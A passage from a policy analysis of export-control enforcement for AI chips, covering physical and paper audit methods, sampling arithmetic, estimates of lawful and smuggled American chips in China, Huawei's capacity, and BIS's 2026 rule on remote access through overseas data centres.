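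Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China. A tracker with its own battery can report from a crate while the chips inside have no power. In a case like Company-1's, such a tracker might have revealed the diversion within days, instead of the months it would have taken with a 90-day deadline.

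But investigators have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, and they can't add one to a server that left years ago. A tracker also shows only its own location, so one placed in the packaging may stay behind when somebody repackages the servers. Trackers are therefore much better suited to building a case against existing suspects than to finding unknown smugglers among thousands of ordinary buyers.

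### The blind period before a chip is switched on

Chips in transit or storage cannot respond to a ping. In the Super Micro case, the whole alleged diversion, through Taiwan, Company-1 and a repackaging operation, took place before any ping-based check could have started.

A deadline for coming online limits how long a buyer can use this excuse, but its length is hard to choose. A 30-day deadline would expose a front company sooner than a 90-day one, but many honest buyers would miss it too, such as those waiting for an electricity connection. A regulator could give those buyers more time if they said where the crates were and let someone visit to check. Such visits would also work for chips that have no location software.

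### Four checks that need no tracking software

Avellar and Grunewald assess four physical or paper-based checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. All four can cover chips sold before any tracking rule.

| Check | What a good result shows | Main costs | What it needs for an older chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | The records agree that the shipment went where the exporter declared | Reviewers' time, partly replaceable by software | Surviving records from the seller, carrier and buyer |
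| On-site inspection | The sampled chips were in the building that day | Travel, trained inspectors and the owner's staff time | The owner's permission to enter |
| Video inspection | The chips appeared to be in the building during the session | Secure cameras or a guided tour, plus an auditor | Cooperative staff on the site |
| Short-notice return | The sampled chips were near enough to arrive on time | Downtime, shipping, and secure storage at an embassy | A serial number and a current owner |

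Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of inspections and return requests as high, video as medium, and document tracing as low. They base these ratings on their own judgement and do not test the methods. They also compare the four methods' costs but give no figures.

#### Document tracing

An auditor would pick a random sample of chips and check each one's export licence, invoice and customs filing against the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. BIS already has the authority to do such audits, though it is unclear how systematically it does them. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the method to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because following a chip through several resellers would require records from foreign firms that may not cooperate.

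That limit excludes many of the routes smugglers use, and direct sales aren't safe either. Company-1 bought directly from the manufacturer, allegedly with false documents. An auditor who read only Company-1's files might have found nothing wrong. Records from the carriers and the landlord would have been a better test, since those companies had less reason to lie.

#### On-site inspection

An inspector can tell that some of a customer's servers are elsewhere if the customer has bought thousands and the building is too small to hold them, even without a list of the serial numbers that should be there.

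The Super Micro allegations show why checking serial numbers is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the people who meet them, look for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a sample of chips and have each sign a message with its identity key. This test works on an H100 without location software, because the inspector already knows where the building is. It takes longer than reading labels, particularly in a warehouse where nothing is plugged in.

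Inspections are too expensive to use everywhere, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has found something odd. A good result can also go out of date quickly, because the owner could move the servers a week later.

#### Video inspection

Video inspection can use fixed cameras in the data centre or a live tour, in which an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives directions. Fixed cameras can show when somebody removes a server, and nuclear inspectors already use them to watch stored material. A tour needs less equipment but shows the building only during the call.

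The main danger is faked video, since AI can now generate convincing live footage. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cameras that sign their footage and auditors who make unpredictable requests, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. These precautions help show that the video is live and comes from the right camera, but they are weaker evidence that the server in the picture works. Video is therefore more useful after an inspector has visited once and confirmed that the machines are real.

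#### Short-notice returns

BIS or an auditor would choose serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. The short deadline is meant to leave too little time to bring a chip back from another country. Requiring owners to use an established courier would make it harder to hide where the parcel was sent from.

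The method saves inspectors from travelling but moves much of the work to the embassies, which would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could lend owners replacement chips while theirs were away.

### How many chips to ask for

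If a fraction *p* of registered chips is missing and an auditor asks for *n* chips at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 95 percent chance of still being there. The chance that all 60 chips in a sample are still there is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent, so a random sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. This holds whether the registry lists ten thousand chips or ten million, because the result depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the total.

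| Share of registered chips missing | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 40% | Almost certain | 6 |

Sampling is very good at exposing a front company. If a buyer has sent 90 percent of its chips to China, two requests have a 99 percent chance of selecting at least one of them. Sampling is much worse at catching a large cloud company that has lost one chip in a thousand.

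A sample drawn from the whole registry would also give investigators few owners to pursue. If 5 percent of chips were missing, 60 requests would turn up three missing chips on average. Testing 1,000 owners separately, with 60 requests each, would mean shipping 60,000 chips. BIS would do better to request a handful of chips from each risky buyer, and more from any buyer whose chips don't all arrive.

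Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the work data centres already do. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a company with 5,000 chips would replace about 22 a year, so a request for 60 would require more than two and a half times as many removals as a normal year's repairs. Their argument holds for a few dozen requests spread across the world, but not for a large sample from one company.

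A missed deadline wouldn't prove diversion either. If 1 percent of honest owners' parcels arrived late because of customs or a missed flight, a sample of 60 would contain at least one late parcel 45 percent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald sensibly treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

### Chips that are not in the registry

The arithmetic applies only to registered chips. Suppose a registry lists one million chips, of which 50,000 are missing, and another 200,000 chips abroad were never registered. A large enough random sample would correctly show that 5 percent of registered chips are missing. But 250,000 of the 1.2 million chips, or 21 percent, are unaccounted for.

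A larger sample would not help, because an unregistered chip has no chance of being selected. The results would be the same whether there were no unregistered chips or two million. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to use a wider range of information about each country.

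The main weakness of return requests for older chips is that a registry built from owners' declarations would miss the owners with the most to hide. A better starting point would be the manufacturer's list of every serial number it has produced. BIS could match those numbers with sales records and owners' declarations, and any unmatched numbers would belong to chips with no known owner. That would give BIS a rough idea of how many such chips there were, but not where they were.

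### BIS's capacity and accredited auditors

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for this work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but that money has to cover far more than its work on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not give BIS all the resources it needs.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act includes ten employees. If all ten only inspected foreign data centres, and each completed a visit every two weeks, they would make 260 visits a year.

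Avellar and Grunewald therefore support an earlier IAPS report's proposal that BIS start accrediting private auditors. An auditor would visit the data centre or run the video session, then upload photographs, serial numbers and a report to a BIS database. BIS staff could then spend their time on discrepancies. Auditors with local offices could do many more visits than a small team from Washington, and some foreign owners might find it easier to admit a private firm than an American official.

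An auditor who depends on the exporter or the data centre for future work has a reason to overlook problems. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case is an extreme example of this conflict of interest. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections. By the same sampling formula, if an auditor had falsified 5 percent of a large set of reports, and repeat visits reliably exposed the false ones, rechecking 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

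Accreditation would not give auditors a right to enter a building, so an owner of older chips could turn away a private auditor as easily as a BIS officer.

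## American chips already in China

By the end of 2025, China probably held American AI chips with as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s. Chinese companies had bought about two-fifths of that lawfully, and smugglers had brought in the rest. The estimate for lawful purchases is fairly reliable because it comes from the accounts of public companies. The smuggled amount could be less than half the middle estimate or more than double it.

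### Lawful purchases

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts the lawful purchases by chip model, mostly using Epoch AI's sales data. It converts them into H100-equivalents based on each model's peak 8-bit operations per second, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100.

| Chip | Lawful purchases by Chinese companies | H100-equivalents |
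|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The total is just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The range is narrow because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so there is little doubt about where they went. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and China's share of those sales is much less certain. The total includes any chips that have since burned out.

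H20s make up three-quarters of these chips but less than half of the computing power. That share probably understates their value, because the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model, according to ChinaTalk. The table therefore gives H20s too little weight for assessing Chinese AI services, as opposed to training runs.

The table leaves out the H200, which Chinese companies could not buy until 2026. Nvidia did not say how many chips were in the $2.4 billion of licensed sales it reported in November. At $25,000 each, a typical manufacturer's price for an H100, the sales would come to 96,000 chips, or slightly fewer if the H200 cost more.

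That is far below what Washington allowed. In May 2026 about ten Chinese firms had licences to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or up to 750,000 in total, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. It is also hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November, which would be worth about $15 billion at the same price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold or the reported number is too high. If the chips are there and Beijing lets them onto the mainland, they will add more computing power than all of China's earlier lawful purchases combined.

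### Estimates of smuggling

The most quoted estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. It comes from CNAS (2025), a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That was their central estimate, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Grunewald and Fist multiplied a likely number of Chinese dealers by a likely number of chips per dealer, using press investigations as a guide. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock in those listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and two dealers can advertise the same batch.

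The 140,000 figure is now largely outdated because it covers a single year in which smugglers had almost no Blackwell chips to sell. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents across 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that the public cases represent about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

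A rough calculation starts with three-quarters of the chips in the Super Micro case, half of those apparently missing from the Singapore company Megaspeed, and all of those in the other cases, or about 190,000 chips. If 80 percent of those allegations are accurate, and the accurate ones account for a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers by sales per dealer, as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000. The two results are close, but they rest partly on the same evidence. Super Micro servers appear in both the prosecutors' case and the *Financial Times* investigation that informs the dealer estimate, and some may be the same machines. Averaging the two results also narrows the final range, which would be fully justified only if their errors were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably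 somewhat wider than the published range.

Two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the 282,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. ChinaTalk raised the middle estimate for 2025 in its separate simulation from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro charges became public.

| Source | Period | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
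| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mostly because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s.

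Customs records offer a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI considers the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia. That would buy about 120,000 H100s, or fewer if the total includes the servers around them. Smuggling through Malaysia alone could therefore account for a large part of the low estimate.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm's commercial model, which follows chips from production to destination, shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted it to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes a kilowatt each.

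However, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole buildings and all the chips are H100s, they amount to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If it covers only the chips and they are all Blackwells, the total is closer to 3.8 million. Even the lower number is well above Epoch AI's middle estimate. Smuggling in 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate does not include, may explain part of the difference. But outsiders cannot check a private model as they can check Epoch AI's list of cases.

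### China's own chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had sold chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s by roughly the end of 2025, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C made up more than three-quarters of this total. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, sold about 470,000 chips, but they are much weaker and add only 70,500 H100-equivalents.

American chips provided about 55 percent of the AI computing power in China, and smuggled American chips alone provided about a third of the total. Even a location check that worked on every American chip would miss the other 45 percent.

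Chinese-made chips' share is probably rising. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which would almost double the domestic total in a year. For American chips to keep a majority, smugglers would have to bring in about 570,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, up from an estimated 480,000 in 2025. That is possible, but the disruption of several large smuggling operations makes it less likely.

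These figures are theoretical peaks. Huawei's chips achieve less in practice because its software is less mature than Nvidia's, and nobody has independently established how much less.

Huawei's output is also small compared with that of Nvidia, which will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much. It is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has relied on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It made the very generous assumption that Huawei would produce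 four million chips in 2027, and still estimated that they would provide only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's chips that year.

### What a location check would add

Confirming the location of a chip that is lawfully in China adds almost nothing, because no location rule bars it from being there. The H200 licences restrict who may use the chips, but a timed reply can't identify the user. Beijing may care more than Washington about whether an H200 is in Hong Kong or on the mainland. But Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, so a timed reply would not reliably show which side of the border a chip was on.

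Records of lawful sales could still help investigators rule out chips that were sold legally. Suppose a landmark server somehow received signed replies from 1,000 chips in China. Any H20s and H800s would probably be lawful. Any H100s would almost certainly not be, because BIS restricted that model in the year Nvidia began shipping it. The same was true of H200s until 2026, but some are now in China under licence. Only serial numbers can distinguish these from smuggled H200s, so the US decision to license the H200 has made a chip registry more useful.

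Very few smuggled chips would reply to a landmark server, since a chip can train a model without contacting one. Nearly all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate reached China before the end of 2025, when no rule required any of them to report, so nothing can be inferred from the lack of reports.

The Megaspeed case shows that missing chips can be detected without tracking software when there is a record of how many to expect. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The gap of about 50,000 gave investigators a reason to question the company. The missing chips may not all have gone to China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

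Public records can sometimes identify the final user as well, which a ping could not do. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that had together bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These chips are a tiny part of the estimated total.

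### What anyone could do next

If BIS knew that a batch of smuggled chips was in a data centre in Shenzhen, most of its options for responding would affect people and companies outside China.

| Remedy | Does it exist today? | Effect on chips already inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting intermediaries | Yes | None |
| Refusing later sales | Yes | None, though fewer may follow |
| Withdrawing repairs and software | Yes, at the manufacturer's discretion | Some, and slow |
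| Diplomatic requests | Yes | None unless Beijing agrees |
| Remote disabling | Not on current Nvidia chips, according to the company | Potentially immediate, on chips built for it |

Prosecution works best when a defendant lives in the United States or travels to a country that will extradite. The charges against Shuwei Shao, reported in CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, may deter other financiers, but Shao is a fugitive. A better location record would strengthen such cases by showing when a batch of chips disappeared, but it would not recover the chips.

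Refusing later sales is faster. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that American investigators asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. But the government had identified suspicious activity in 2024, so shipments may have continued for months before Nvidia acted. A smuggler can also start again with a new company.

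Withdrawing support is the only existing remedy that can reach hardware in China without anyone's consent. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled clusters, which raises doubts about how usable they are at large scale. One failed chip can hold up a training job running on thousands. But Chinese technicians can do some repairs themselves. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), whose team travelled through Asia, describes independent shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards of banned Nvidia cards. Such shops may struggle more with a rack of Blackwell chips than with a single card. So withdrawing support probably makes smuggled chips less reliable and more expensive to run, without putting them out of use.

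A diplomatic request to Beijing would have little chance of success. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, as Epoch AI points out, so Chinese police would have no obvious offence to investigate. A transit country has more grounds to investigate. Singapore, for example, opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. An early request to a government like Singapore's could stop a shipment still in a warehouse there.

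Remote disabling would have the most direct effect, but the Chip Security Act does not require it. Requiring it later would do little about chips already in China, because their owners could refuse the update. Even a new chip, if it stopped only when ordered to, would keep running as long as its owner kept it offline. To work against a smuggler, the chip would have to stop unless its permission was regularly renewed, as in the 5G design. That would give an American company or agency continuing power over every honest customer's hardware.

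### Beijing's questions about the H20

Chinese officials objected to tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It told Nvidia to explain any backdoor risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents.

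Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them.

Nvidia's reply addressed control of the chips more directly than their location. A timing check doesn't let anyone operate a chip, so Nvidia could truthfully deny having a backdoor while developing its location software. A Chinese regulator could still reasonably ask whether a future American law might make that software compulsory.

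The June wording of the Chip Security Act appears to cover every exported AI chip of the relevant kind, including those sold to Chinese companies under licence. A location check on a licensed chip would have little to detect, because the chip would already be in China, the country these checks are meant to keep chips out of. The Secretary of Commerce would therefore have good reason to choose a method other than pings for licensed sales to China.

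Beijing has motives besides security for limiting imports of American chips. After the United States lifted its block on the H20, China restricted imports of the chip. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the slow start of H200 deliveries partly to Beijing's security concerns. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET offers another explanation, that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

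Both motives lead to the same policy, so it is difficult to tell how much tracking matters. But in August 2026 Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s, as James reported. Beijing would be unlikely to have approved the chips for two of its largest technology companies if it were convinced they contained an American off switch. The security concern may well be sincere, but Beijing evidently weighs it against the need for computing power.

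### Whether tracking would send buyers to Huawei

Opponents of tracking fear that foreign customers who distrust American chips will buy Chinese ones. Jensen Huang argued more broadly in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The Cyberspace Administration's questions give the fear some support, since the agency gave a bill that had not yet reached a committee vote as a reason for suspicion.

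Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Export controls and Beijing's import restrictions explain this growth much better than a location requirement does, because none was in force at the time.

Huawei also can't easily serve customers who want to switch, because Chinese factories can barely keep up with existing orders. In an argument about whether to sell China more powerful Nvidia chips, the Institute for Progress wrote that Chinese companies cannot meet demand at home or abroad, and that Beijing will probably create demand for their chips whatever the United States sells. If so, a location check would make little difference to Huawei's sales in the next year or two, though it might let Huawei charge more for the chips it can make.

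Black-market prices suggest that Chinese buyers still strongly prefer Nvidia. In Epoch AI's list of cases, one batch of smuggled chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another worth $180 million sold for $230 million. These buyers paid extra for hardware that came with no warranty and a risk of losing supply. Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). A small signed program seems unlikely to deter customers who accept these prices and risks, although a kill switch might.

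The risk will grow if Huawei solves its memory problem. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei might then have chips to spare for customers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, who have more freedom to choose than Chinese companies. The Act's stronger mechanisms would come years after the first ones, so the department should judge them against what Huawei can supply by then.

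Supporters of tracking, including IAPS, predict that it will lead to wider exports, but American policy hasn't worked that way so far. The government allowed H20 and then H200 sales to China without requiring location checks, and it tightened export rules for five other countries even though Nvidia already had location software.

The prediction is weak for China itself, even in principle. The United States objects to selling a B300 to a company in Shanghai because of what the company might do with it, which a location check cannot show. The argument is much stronger for Malaysia or Thailand, where the fear is that chips will leave the country. If BIS rewarded enrolment there with easier licences, buyers would have a reason to prefer a tracked Nvidia chip to an untracked Huawei one.

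## Overseas data centres rented by Chinese companies

A chip can pass every location check in Malaysia while a company in China trains a model on it. In the Megaspeed case, investigators asked about the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites. The 86,000 that Nvidia did find also matter, because Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, as Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

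A customer can use rented chips entirely over the internet, by uploading its code and data, running the job and downloading the results. Even a trained model with three trillion parameters is easy to move. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes up three terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 40 minutes. The customer can then run the model on chips in China.

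Rented chips are easier for a regulator to cut off than smuggled ones. A Malaysian data centre can close a customer's account in minutes, while nobody outside China can easily stop a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Closing the account doesn't get back a model that the customer has already downloaded.

### Arrangements in Johor and Thailand

A firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba in the Malaysian group YTL's data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If an exporter had shipped those chips to Malaysia lawfully, an inspector would find working servers at the right address and a landmark server in Singapore would get prompt replies from them, but Alibaba's name might appear only in contracts and account records.

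In a more contested case, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July 2026 of breaking export controls to build its Kimi K3 model. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". The GB300 is a Blackwell product. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

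Under the export rules in force in July, if Moonshot or one of its subsidiaries bought the servers, someone needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused. But if an independent Thai company owned the servers and rented them out, the rental by itself probably broke no export rule.

### Renting and owning before November 2026

BIS had long treated renting out computing capacity as a service, not an export. In January 2009, years before anyone trained a large language model, it said in an advisory opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who logs in to somebody else's server receives only the results of its own calculations, not the hardware, software or technology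 that an exporter would send abroad.

The rules for owning chips were much stricter. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia. The same applies to parents headquartered in Macau or in the other countries of Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo.

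For about a year, exporters could reasonably wonder whether this requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new section, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. A seller could have concluded that it was free to ship Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that conclusion on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS said it had stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule added, and the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries predated that rule. BIS's reading is more natural, since it would have been odd to ban sales to a company in Shanghai but allow them to its branch in Johor. Still, a law firm's summary, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License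 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), treats the earlier position as ambiguous. An exporter that sold to a subsidiary during that year would surely raise the ambiguity in its defence.

Under the guidance, "bona fide" data centre operators whose activities otherwise complied with export rules could keep using, storing and servicing their chips until BIS gave further notice.

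The guidance also did not restrict renting. In the summer of 2026, a Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive even one H100, but the same company could generally rent 10,000 from an unrelated Malaysian owner. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House passed his bill to extend export controls to remote access.

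### Who needs a licence now

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, deals with much of this gap. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule counts foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents as Chinese, and it treats companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries in the same way.

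The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it by renting to a Singapore broker that it knows is acting for a customer in Beijing. BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial when a Chinese-owned company abroad wants to buy the chips itself.

Morrison Foerster reports that an amount is significant if its aggregate total processing performance exceeds 12 million. An H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

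| Nvidia chip | Approximate total processing performance | Number of chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100, H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 220 |

*Calculated from Nvidia's published peak speeds.*

This is a small cluster for a leading AI company. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training compute at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The limit also seems inconsistent with the H200 licences, which let a single Chinese firm buy roughly a hundred times the amount at which a Malaysian company renting to that firm now needs a licence.

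The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to supplying "an entity", which leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. A cautious operator would therefore add them together.

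BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat to national security. American companies get no such general exemption. They avoid the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and the four other countries BIS singled out if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That exemption covers only the requirement for those five destinations, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Johor would still need a licence to supply a large Chinese customer there.

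The rule does not appear to cover data centres in the United States, because it applies only when there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia causes none of these. Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so this is a large gap, and closing it would probably take a law like Lawler's bill.

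The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. BIS must still process the licences.

### Chips installed before the rule

The November rule reaches older chips much more directly than the Chip Security Act would, because it regulates whom a data centre serves. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents them to local banks. It needs no licence to continue, but it would need one to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba in 2027, even though the chips would stay in the same racks.

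BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to supplying a large Chinese customer as a change of end use, and therefore as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original export. BIS exempts many foreign products that have only a small American component, but the company's servers don't qualify for that exemption.

This interpretation could also affect location verification, because the Chip Security Act applies to in-country transfers too. If taking on a large Chinese customer counts as an in-country transfer under the Act, an old server in Johor might need a location check, even though BIS would already know where it was.

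This scheme is harder to apply to a data centre that was already serving a large Chinese customer before the rule came out, because nothing about its chips has changed. BIS gave these operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be threatening the operator's next purchase rather than punishing the existing service directly. The threat should work well on a growing cloud company but poorly on one with a full building and no plans to expand.

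Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a good argument that their rentals were lawful when they began.

| Arrangement in Malaysia | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys H100s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence needed |
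| It rents 1,000 H100s it already owns to a new Chinese customer | No licence | Licence needed |
| It continues to rent 1,000 H100s to an existing Chinese customer | No licence | Licence needed by 17 February 2027 |
| It rents 100 H100s it already owns to its only Chinese customer | No licence | No licence |
| It rents 1,000 H100s it already owns to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No licence | No licence |

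### Checking who the customer is

To apply the rule, a data centre must know who its customers are and how much computing power each one gets. BIS requires "robust due diligence", including a search for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In its H200 licences, BIS already asked Chinese buyers for similar checks on their remote users.

The simplest procedure is to verify the account holder. An operator can ask for a company's registration papers and the identity documents of the person signing the contract, then compare them with login locations and the bank account used to pay the bills. This intrudes little on customers, because a cloud company already collects much of the information for billing. It would expose a customer in Beijing who gave a false address but paid from a Chinese bank, though not a real Singapore company renting on someone else's behalf. A private network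 connection can also make a login from Shanghai appear to come from Singapore.

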